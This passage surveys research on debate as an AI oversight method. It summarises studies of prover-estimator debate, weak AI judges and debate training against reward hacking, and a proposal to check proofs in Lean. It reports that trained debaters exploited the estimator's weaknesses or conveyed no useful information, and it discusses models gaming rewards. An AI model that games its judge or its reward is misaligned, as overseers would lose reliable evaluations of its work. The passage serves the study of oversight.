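In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training finds good strategies for prover-estimator debate. The agents instead settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. This does not contradict the theorem, which shows that honest play is the best outcome for the agents but not that ordinary training methods will reach it. Better training might still succeed.

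*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that prover-estimator debate avoids obfuscated arguments only when the work can be split in a sufficiently stable way. It proposes another protocol with guarantees for the worst case instead of the average, and aims to make honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

Simpler forms of debate have had more success in experiments, which usually use a weaker AI in place of the human judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compared debate with having a single AI advise the judge, using problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate led to better verdicts only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A judge who can't follow the disputed step gains little from having only that step to consider. One successful pairing had Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and the slightly older Opus 4.5 as the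 judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a defence against the kind of gaming that ImpossibleBench measures. A weaker model judged a stronger one during training, and adding debate reduced the gaming but required more computing power. An answer counted as a success if it was correct, even if the reasoning behind it was faulty. According to the paper, debate may work less well on value judgements and other questions without a definite answer, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

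Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring an AI to support each mathematical claim with a proof that Lean can check, because a single wrong step can ruin a proof. They would use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, none of which decides the result alone. In the drug example, Lean could confirm the statistical reasoning, and a person would judge whether one disputed study had been properly conducted.
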